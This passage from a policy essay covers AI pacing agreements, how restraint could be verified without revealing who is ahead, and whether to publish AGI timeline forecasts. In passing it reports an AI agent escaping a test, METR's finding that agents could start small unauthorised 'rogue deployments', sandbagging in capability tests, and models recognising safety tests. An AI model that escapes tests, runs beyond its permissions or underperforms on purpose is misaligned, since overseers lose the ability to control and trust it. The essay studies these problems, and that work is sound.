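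The calls for a slower industry had broader aims. In July employees of AI companies issued an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same. (How such evaluators could check restraint is a separate problem.)

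Forecasts probably mattered more here. An agent that escapes from a test is a reason to build better tests, but not necessarily for the whole industry to slow down. The case for slowing down depends on what comes next, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. Plausibly, the accidents made people pay attention and the forecasts shaped what they asked for.

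An earlier episode gives this reading some support. In March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. There had been no accident like the one at Hugging Face, and no leading developer announced a pause. News about capability can apparently prompt a call for restraint without an accident, but the actual pauses came only after one. There are too few cases to be confident, though, and the models of 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4, so the same warning may simply have become easier to believe.

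Commercial interests could explain part of the change. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. Kimi K3 had appeared two months before Amodei's essay, showing the American leaders that a Chinese competitor was close behind. This may have made common rules more attractive to them, especially if the rules also applied to China, although a simple view of racing predicts that they would become less willing to slow down. The pauses are harder to explain as self-interest, because they delayed the companies' own work while rivals could continue.

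Governments drew no single conclusion either. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. The summer's accidents are an obvious reason for an incident channel. But the two leaders were also negotiating about trade and military matters, and might have wanted an AI agreement for diplomatic reasons.

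Trump still refused to slow American development. The Associated Press reported that he ruled out "putting on brakes" and, on 29 September, vowed never to stifle AI. That same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. The company heads who wanted a slower pace had heard much the same forecasts and accident reports as Trump, but they were asking for restraint that would also bind their competitors. Trump would have had to restrain American companies before knowing whether China would restrain its own.

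## Verifying restraint without revealing who is ahead

A government that doubts whether its rival will slow down could ask to inspect the rival's laboratories. But an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has slowed down may also learn how capable its models are, how close it is to its next advance, and where an attack would do the most damage. An inspection meant to check a rival's conduct can therefore also reveal who is ahead and by how much.

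### Two requirements for an arms agreement

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is the conflict between verifying restraint and concealing who is ahead. Fearon's account of private information explains why states may be unable to prove their strength or resolve, but a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its opponent inspect it.

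In their model, state B could secretly develop a weapon and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an attack or its own arms build-up, or offers B a share of a disputed prize. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then spend k for a chance q of completing the weapon. If it does, A detects the work with probability τ, which is higher if B is open. Openness may also improve A's prospects in a war and worsen B's.

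Under an agreement, B doesn't arm and A offers it better terms. Monitoring must then be good enough to deter B from cheating, which requires

δ[q + τ(1 − q)]S ≥ δq(N − P) − k.

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next period, and S is what they save together by avoiding punishment. N is what war would be worth to B once it had the weapon, and P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

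Monitoring must also be safe for B, which requires

1 + δW + δ[qN + (1 − q)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where W is what A would get by attacking while B is open, and C is what B would get with no agreement. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over time. If A could gain too much by exploiting the inspections, and B by expelling the inspectors and arming, no division of the prize would satisfy both.

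Suppose a period is a month, the prize is worth 1 a month, and δ is 0.99, so the whole prize is worth 100. A war now is worth 60 to A and 25 to B. B's weapons programme reduces B's payoff by 0.2 a month and has a 10% chance of success each month. If it succeeds, war would be worth 70 to B. Without an agreement, A attacks immediately. A's spies have only a 5% chance of detecting the programme in any month, which is too low to deter B. The table shows whether inspections could solve the problem.

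| Value of war that shifts from B to A for every 10 points of extra detection | Lowest monthly detection that deters B | Highest monthly detection that is safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 23% | 59% | Yes |
| 6 | 33% | 23% | No |

In the last row, any inspection good enough to deter B would also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be certain. They assume that periods are short enough for A to respond before B has made much progress.

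### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, so other countries had good reason to insist on inspections. To convince them, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and also protected Saddam.

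Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with Saddam's security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened the regime. This is less certain than their finding that Saddam feared inspections, because Congress had made his removal official American policy in 1998, and an inspection that found no weapons might not have satisfied everyone in Washington.

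Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

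Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors.

These three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure counts spending in arms races where the problem arose, whether or not the problem caused it. Governments can also use security as an excuse to refuse inspections. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Companies that cite commercial secrets when they refuse outside scrutiny may have similar motives.

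### How arms control limits what inspectors learn

Negotiators can choose limits that outsiders can check by counting. Outsiders could use satellites to count long-range missile silos, for instance, without learning how the missiles worked.

Under managed access, inspectors enter only agreed places or see only part of what is there. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors could therefore miss some weapons work, but they also learned less that could help an attacker choose targets.

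An information barrier is a device that measures something secret but tells the inspector only whether it breaks the rules. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles used this idea. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, before deciding that Soviet inspectors would learn too much from them in America. It then suggested a narrower procedure for a Soviet factory whose permitted long-range missile partly resembled a banned one:

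1. American inspectors watch the factory's exits.
2. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile stops for a check.
3. A sensor shows whether the missile is of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.
4. A permitted missile goes on its way, while a banned one is evidence of a violation.

The inspectors could still count the missiles that left, so the procedure protected the missiles' design better than it protected the factory's output. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations elsewhere, but they judged the risk of detection high enough.

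Scientists have also built prototype devices that check nuclear warheads by measuring their radiation and showing only a green or red light. The host must be sure the device isn't secretly recording the measurements, and the inspector must be sure the host hasn't rigged the light. One remedy is to make several copies of the device and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

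Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret if the inspector can ask unlimited questions. Seven questions about whether a training run was larger than a chosen size can narrow the possible range to 1/128 of its original width. An agreement should fix the thresholds in advance.

### What AI proposals would disclose

The main proposals differ in what they disclose and to whom. The last column gives their status in late November 2026.

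| Proposal | What it discloses | Who learns it | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of training above a computing threshold | Conduct, and standing if the report gives exact figures | A government | Yes, in the United States and the European Union |
| Checks on chips or data centres | Conduct, if the result is only yes or no | A rival government or joint body | Not to verify an AI agreement |
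| Confidential reports | Conduct, standing, distance and danger | A government or outside assessor | Yes, with four companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Conduct, standing, distance and danger | The evaluators, and the public in part | Yes, at Anthropic, with a first phase agreed at OpenAI |
| Publication of internal capabilities | Standing and distance | Everyone, including rivals | Only in part |

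A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. METR commented on a proposed rule for regular reports in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and two months later METR advised the government to prepare to require such reports in case they became necessary. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission when training passes 10²⁵ operations. None of these rules asked developers to stop at the threshold, so crossing it reveals little about restraint. A report would show restraint only if developers had agreed to stay below the threshold, and rivals would need a way to check that the report was true.

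Computer chips are easier to check than algorithms because they are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. It proposes installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate centre that both sides have checked and trust. The hardware might, for example, make tamper-proof records of what the chips did. The trusted centre could then test the records against the agreed rules and tell the other side only whether the laboratory had complied.

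Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms improve quickly, that developers can spread training over many small data centres, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They still expect verification to be workable for data centres, but not for detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons. Their confidence depends on equipment that doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale. Baker (2025) also says in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that several research problems need significant progress before states could verify compliance confidently.

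### Confidential reports and embedded evaluators

Outside assessors have made more progress inside companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included confidential information only with the companies' approval.

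METR investigated the risk that AI agents might start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them highly robust. The public report therefore contained information about danger, while METR also learned about standing and distance.

The companies could withdraw without outsiders finding out, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These concessions make the report weak at holding a company to account, but avoiding comparisons also helped to hide who was ahead. An agreement to slow down would still need to hide who is ahead, but without letting companies leave silently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to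 October 2026.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than those who receive reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose earlier in development. In his September essay, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this kind of access.

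Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the six received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

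OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the White House accord on outside evaluation, but the accord alone does not commit them to giving evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic.

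Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. But bank regulators have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access.

METR now works with rival companies and may learn which of them is ahead. Evaluators become more valuable targets for spies as they learn more. Coe and Vaynman warn that a trusted third party fails if one side can penetrate it, as the CIA did with inspectors in Iraq. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key to use public models, but believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

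### When a check on speed becomes a forecast

An outside assessment of Anthropic in November shows how hard it is to disclose a company's conduct without also revealing its progress. In this assessment, which was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the causes of the acceleration partly to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

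The finding was about conduct, but even with the method hidden, it also suggested that more powerful AI was closer than people had thought. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it persuaded many people to expect faster progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The measurement was also too imprecise to enforce a speed limit. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the increase at about 1.3 to 3 times. If companies had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR could not have told from this estimate whether Anthropic had complied. A private check against an agreed limit would reveal less to rivals, but the evaluators would need a more precise measure of speed.

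Publishing internal capabilities in full could shorten the detection lag enough for pacing to last, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it would also show every competitor who is ahead. To verify restraint, it therefore seems better to give an evaluator confidential access and publish only a limited answer, provided that rivals trust the evaluator.

### Whether software progress is too easy to hide

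A laboratory could obey a limit on training runs while secretly finding better algorithms. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, doubling B's monthly chance of success from 10% to 20% raises the required detection rate from 21% to 48%, even if inspections reveal nothing else. At a 30% chance of success, the required rate is 84%. Advances that are quick and hard to see therefore require much better monitoring than battleships do.

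A fixed computing limit also weakens over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after three years a training run at the limit can achieve what would originally have taken 27 times as much computing. The limit would have to fall by two thirds every year to hold capability steady, and nobody could choose the right reduction without knowing about the secret algorithms.

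Harack and colleagues assume rapid algorithmic progress. That assumption does not remove this difficulty, but their proposal can cover what chips do as well as how many are running. A secret algorithm gives a developer little advantage until it runs on many chips, and verification hardware could catch that use if the agreement prohibited it. Small experiments and ideas that researchers work out on paper would be much harder to detect.

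Another possibility is to test each laboratory's best model in the trusted data centre and report only whether it exceeds an agreed level of capability. That would account for better algorithms, but a laboratory could withhold its best model. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, as an open problem in such tests. Embedded evaluators could look for a withheld model and question the people who built it.

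The objection is therefore strong against relying on a single check of training size, but weaker against combining chip monitoring, capability tests and evaluators, because a laboratory would have to deceive all three for long enough to gain a useful lead. No one has yet shown that this combination would work between hostile governments.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also give a trailing rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology if the leader shares other technical discoveries. Neither side needs perfect monitoring. The bargain can work even when nobody would believe a promise of money, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

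When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. Suppose, for example, that the laggard has a probability p of winning a prize worth 100 if it races. Racing then raises the laggard's expected payoff by 100p and lowers the leader's by the same amount. Sharing discoveries lowers the leader's payoff by 10 and raises the laggard's by 30. The bargain works only if p is between 10% and 30%. Below 10%, the leader would rather face the race than keep sharing, and above 30%, the laggard would rather race than accept the discoveries.

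Both sides must therefore have some idea of who is ahead and by how much, so the bargain is hard to combine with keeping their positions secret. The leader must also be careful about what it shares. In the example, sharing a discovery that raised the laggard's chance of winning from 25% to 35% would end the bargain, while sharing one that improved its medicine or energy supply would not. Harack and colleagues think states could share knowledge about AI risks today, if the sender can tolerate the danger that the recipient will misuse it.

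## The argument over publishing AI timeline forecasts

An evaluator inside an AI company can report whether the company has kept to a limit without revealing anything else. A forecaster who expects powerful AI within a few years has a harder choice, because publishing that forecast helps people prepare but may also make them race. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to publish such forecasts.

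### Why a forecaster might hold back

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separates openness about how AI works from openness about what it can do and how fast its developers expect it to improve. He worries more about sharing algorithms and code, because if every developer has the same ones, the race becomes closer and the leader can no longer pause without losing the lead. If a finished system needs six more months of safety work, a developer with a one-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. Bostrom is less sure about sharing capabilities and expected timelines, which he says has a "mixed effect" because it helps society oversee AI and adapt to it but may also make the race worse.

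A timeline forecast reveals no algorithms, so it can intensify a race only by changing what people want to do, most directly by attracting money. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic forecasts draw in funding and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. They cite Moore's Law as a precedent. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers built their plans around it, and Gordon Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that pace. Sarma and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a shared timeline can also help safety researchers and regulators coordinate.

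Belsunces Gonçalves adds that hype gives investors the impression that their chance to invest will soon pass, so they commit money for fear of missing out. A short timeline is especially likely to have this effect, because an investor who expects AGI in 2027 can't wait until 2028 to see whether the forecast was right.

Describing AI development as a race carries a separate risk, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, even if the rival hasn't started. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that race language, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They recommend looking for descriptions that encourage collaboration.

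According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it isn't independent support for his earlier warning. A forecaster can publish a date without mentioning China, but a company that wants more money or fewer rules can easily link that date to a race with China.

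### The self-fulfilling forecast

*AI 2027* combined a forecast date with a story about an AI race. Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, responded that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that enough hype about a technology attracts venture capital, which helps it succeed. She also objected that the scenario makes readers feel powerless. Its two endings depend on whether one committee votes to slow down, and she found little in it about what anyone else could do.

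Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote reproduced in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they write that they "emphatically are not" trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their scenario won't happen. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo repeated that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation. But their intentions don't resolve Huang's objection, because a forecast can encourage a race that its author opposes.

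Kokotajlo gave her a fuller answer online, which she summarises on the podcast. He didn't expect the scenario to affect events much. He planned to offer a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and thought they would make more sense to people who understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people quietly influencing events, because he didn't believe there were any "adults in the room" to leave the problem to.

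Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrated his influence. The scenario's website had almost a million visitors within weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025). There is also some tension in Kokotajlo's reply, because a forecast that changes nobody's plans can't help anyone prepare. The reply works best if AI developers already believed most of what was in the scenario, while officials and the public learned a good deal from it.

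### Why silence may not slow anyone down

Paul Christiano makes that argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and was encouraging it to publish more. He discusses what current models can do, but much of his reasoning also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Christiano argues that the people pushing hardest for progress learn least from published results, because they work with the models themselves. They are also already trying to grow so fast that they are running short of computing power and trained scientists, so a little more enthusiasm adds little speed. But government and company policies depend heavily on whether people agree about what AI can do. A company that underestimates its next model may also protect it poorly against theft, or trust a safety test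 that the model can recognise as a test.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes. He considers the harm small partly because extra investment today uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now, through better AI agents, would slow it by half a day later, though he considers anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thinks an extra day is worth at least twice as much later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and governments are paying more attention, so the half-day gained later would make up for the day lost now. The world would come out ahead if the later slowdown were 0.9 days, but would lose the whole day if there were no slowdown.

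This argument is weaker for a forecast that AGI is only a year or two away. If the forecast brings in money that speeds up the final stretch, there may be no later slowdown.

Withholding forecasts also fails to correct false beliefs that are already driving a race, such as the American overestimates of German bomb work and Soviet missiles. In an AI race, an accurate forecast that the prize was distant could remove one reason to hurry. But a forecaster who published only reassuring results would soon lose this benefit, because readers would learn to treat silence as a sign that the prize was near.

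Governments also need time to prepare, since they can't train inspectors or negotiate a treaty in the last few months before a breakthrough. Bostrom suggests that better forecasts of the risk of losing control of AI would lead to more investment in safety when it is most needed. Openness about an AI project's goals and plans might also build trust between rivals. Secrecy could damage trust, since a government that discovered that experts had hidden a short timeline would have reason to doubt their later reassurances.

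*AI 2027* also has defenders who worry more about complacency than panic. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that most people outside AI safety and governance underreact to such forecasts. That is probably true, but a few companies or governments are enough to start a race, and the average reader's response is weak evidence of how they will respond.

### When faster progress is welcome

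Some people see acceleration as a reason to publish. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year might save up to 1% of everyone now alive. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore accept that acceleration if it raised the chance of AI killing everyone by less than about one percentage point. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

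Others welcome faster AI development because they worry about China. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China will use it to achieve global dominance. People who agree should welcome a forecast of short timelines if it makes American developers work faster, although a public forecast would also reach Chinese developers.

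Sceptics of short timelines have less reason to fear acceleration but may still dislike the forecasts. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction". If that is right, superintelligence isn't coming soon, so the forecast won't hasten a catastrophe. But it could still lead people to waste money, or persuade two governments to race to build a technology that is beyond them both.

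### A break-even calculation

The main disagreement is about how much acceleration publication would add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that publishing a forecast has a 30% chance of leading to better preparation, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. On average, preparation then lowers the risk by 1.2 points. Suppose also that acceleration, if it happens, raises the risk by 5 points. Publication breaks even if it adds 24 percentage points to the chance of acceleration, because 24% of 5 is 1.2. In general, publication reduces the risk if

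pG > aH,

where p is the added chance of better preparation, G is how much preparation lowers the risk, a is the added chance of acceleration and H is how much acceleration raises the risk.

The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only a, which depends on who already has the information. All its values are invented.

| Who has the forecast before publication | Added chance of acceleration | Effect of acceleration on risk | Net effect of publication on risk |
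|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 40% | +2.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Some rivals | 20% | +1.0 point | −0.2 points |
| All rivals, but not their investors or governments | 10% | +0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Rivals, investors and governments | 0% | 0 | −1.2 points |

With these numbers, publication does harm if no rival already has the forecast and helps if they all do. Similarly, in the two-laboratory game, publication does the most harm if neither laboratory already has the forecast and no harm if both do.

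The table also shows that a forecast's effect doesn't depend only on whether developers already know what it says. If a forecast such as *Situational Awareness* leads investors to provide much more money, the third row could look more like the first.

Publication also helps less if the people who would prepare already know the forecast. If half of the preparation would have happened anyway, the average benefit falls to 0.6 points and the break-even chance to 12%, so publication does harm in the second row. Acceleration could also leave less time to prepare. If it halved the benefit of preparation, the break-even chance would fall from the original 24% to about 21%.

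The calculation is more favourable to publication for someone who values speed for the sake of people alive today. If acceleration brings a life-saving superintelligence a year sooner, the 1% of people it saves offsets one of the 5 percentage points of extra risk, and the break-even chance rises to 30%. That still doesn't justify publication in the first row.

With these stakes, Christiano's guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harms would mean that publication adds only about 2 to 5 percentage points to the chance of acceleration. An increase that small is plausible for test results that developers have already seen, but less plausible for a forecast that persuades a government to start its own AGI project.

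### What forecasters have done

There seems to be no well-documented case of a forecaster withholding an AI timeline specifically to avoid a race. Some cases may have gone undocumented, because someone who kept a forecast secret for this reason would probably not announce it.

The closest cases involve information related to forecasts. In 2023 ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of the agents it had built, though Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more. Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published its work on AI capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. By 2026, however, it was publicly reporting how much of its research was being done by AI.

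Forecasters have also held back because they doubted their numbers. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report on AI timelines. She asked readers not to share it widely in forms such as isolated charts on social media, saying it might contain errors and didn't yet represent her organisation's view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that saying "I don't know" can be better than giving a wrong answer, but that if he had to name a direction, he would say her timelines were too long.

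### Choices between publication and silence

A forecaster who wants to help people prepare without encouraging a race has several intermediate choices.

| Choice | What it could weaken | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a range instead of one date | Overreliance on a single number | Less guidance for people who must set deadlines |
| Describe the danger alongside the timeline | The expected reward from racing | Some readers may notice only how powerful the technology is |
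| Brief selected people in confidence | The flow of money and new competitors into the race | An advantage for those people, and less public scrutiny |
| Delay publication | The rush to act before anyone has proposed an alternative | Time to prepare |
| Forecast what would happen under an agreement | The belief that a race is inevitable | A forecast that is harder to check |

A forecast's range helps only if readers remember it. In May 2025 Kokotajlo told Douthat that his best guess had moved to 2028, but the *New York Times* published the interview under a headline about "total A.I. domination" in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that its median date was later than the most likely one because any of several shocks could delay progress. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each independently have a 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 66%.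 In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms expects a backlash from people who treat the date as a firm prediction, and wishes the scenario had warned of this more visibly, rather than in places such as a footnote. A forecaster could put the range in the title, but should not widen it beyond what the evidence justifies just to calm the race.

Warnings about danger do not guarantee restraint either. Vice President Vance read the warning in *AI 2027* and still worried about China. A firm that expects a catastrophe whatever it does may even speed up, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models. A warning is therefore more useful if it shows how much safer a slower pace would be.

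Anyone giving confidential briefings must decide whom to trust. Bostrom notes that some people would prefer to inform only audiences they consider constructive, and might cite Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops as a warning about public debate. Supporters of direct democracy would reply that the decision is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials, who may put their own interests first. Briefing one developer is particularly risky because it helps that developer at its rival's expense, as in the two-laboratory game. Briefing a government avoids this problem but may lead the government to take over the leading AI projects. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities makes this more likely, because the government can see when and where to intervene. A takeover might stop a race between companies but intensify one between countries.

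Huang suggests that the AI Futures Project could have delayed its scenario until its policy recommendations were ready, which would have given readers something to do besides worry or race. But a few weeks after publication the project said only that it "may" start working on recommendations, so the wait could have been long. A six-month delay uses up a quarter of the time left to prepare if AGI is two years away, but only a twentieth if it is ten years away. Delay therefore takes the smallest share of that time when the forecast timeline is long, and long timelines are also the least likely to start a rush.

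A conditional forecast comes closest to answering Huang's complaint about powerlessness. Sarma and colleagues recommend estimating how timelines would differ under different policies, because officials can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether their decisions could change it. For example, a forecaster might predict AGI in 2029 with a 20% risk of catastrophe if companies race, or in 2032 with an 8% risk if they keep an agreement. Rivals could then see what they would gain and give up under the agreement. Nobody could fully check the forecast afterwards, because only one of the two futures would happen, and its value would depend on realistic assumptions about enforcement. A dishonest party could also use the forecast to see how far ahead it would get by cheating. A forecaster could reduce that danger by publishing the benefits of the agreement and sharing the analysis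 of cheating only with the people designing the inspections.
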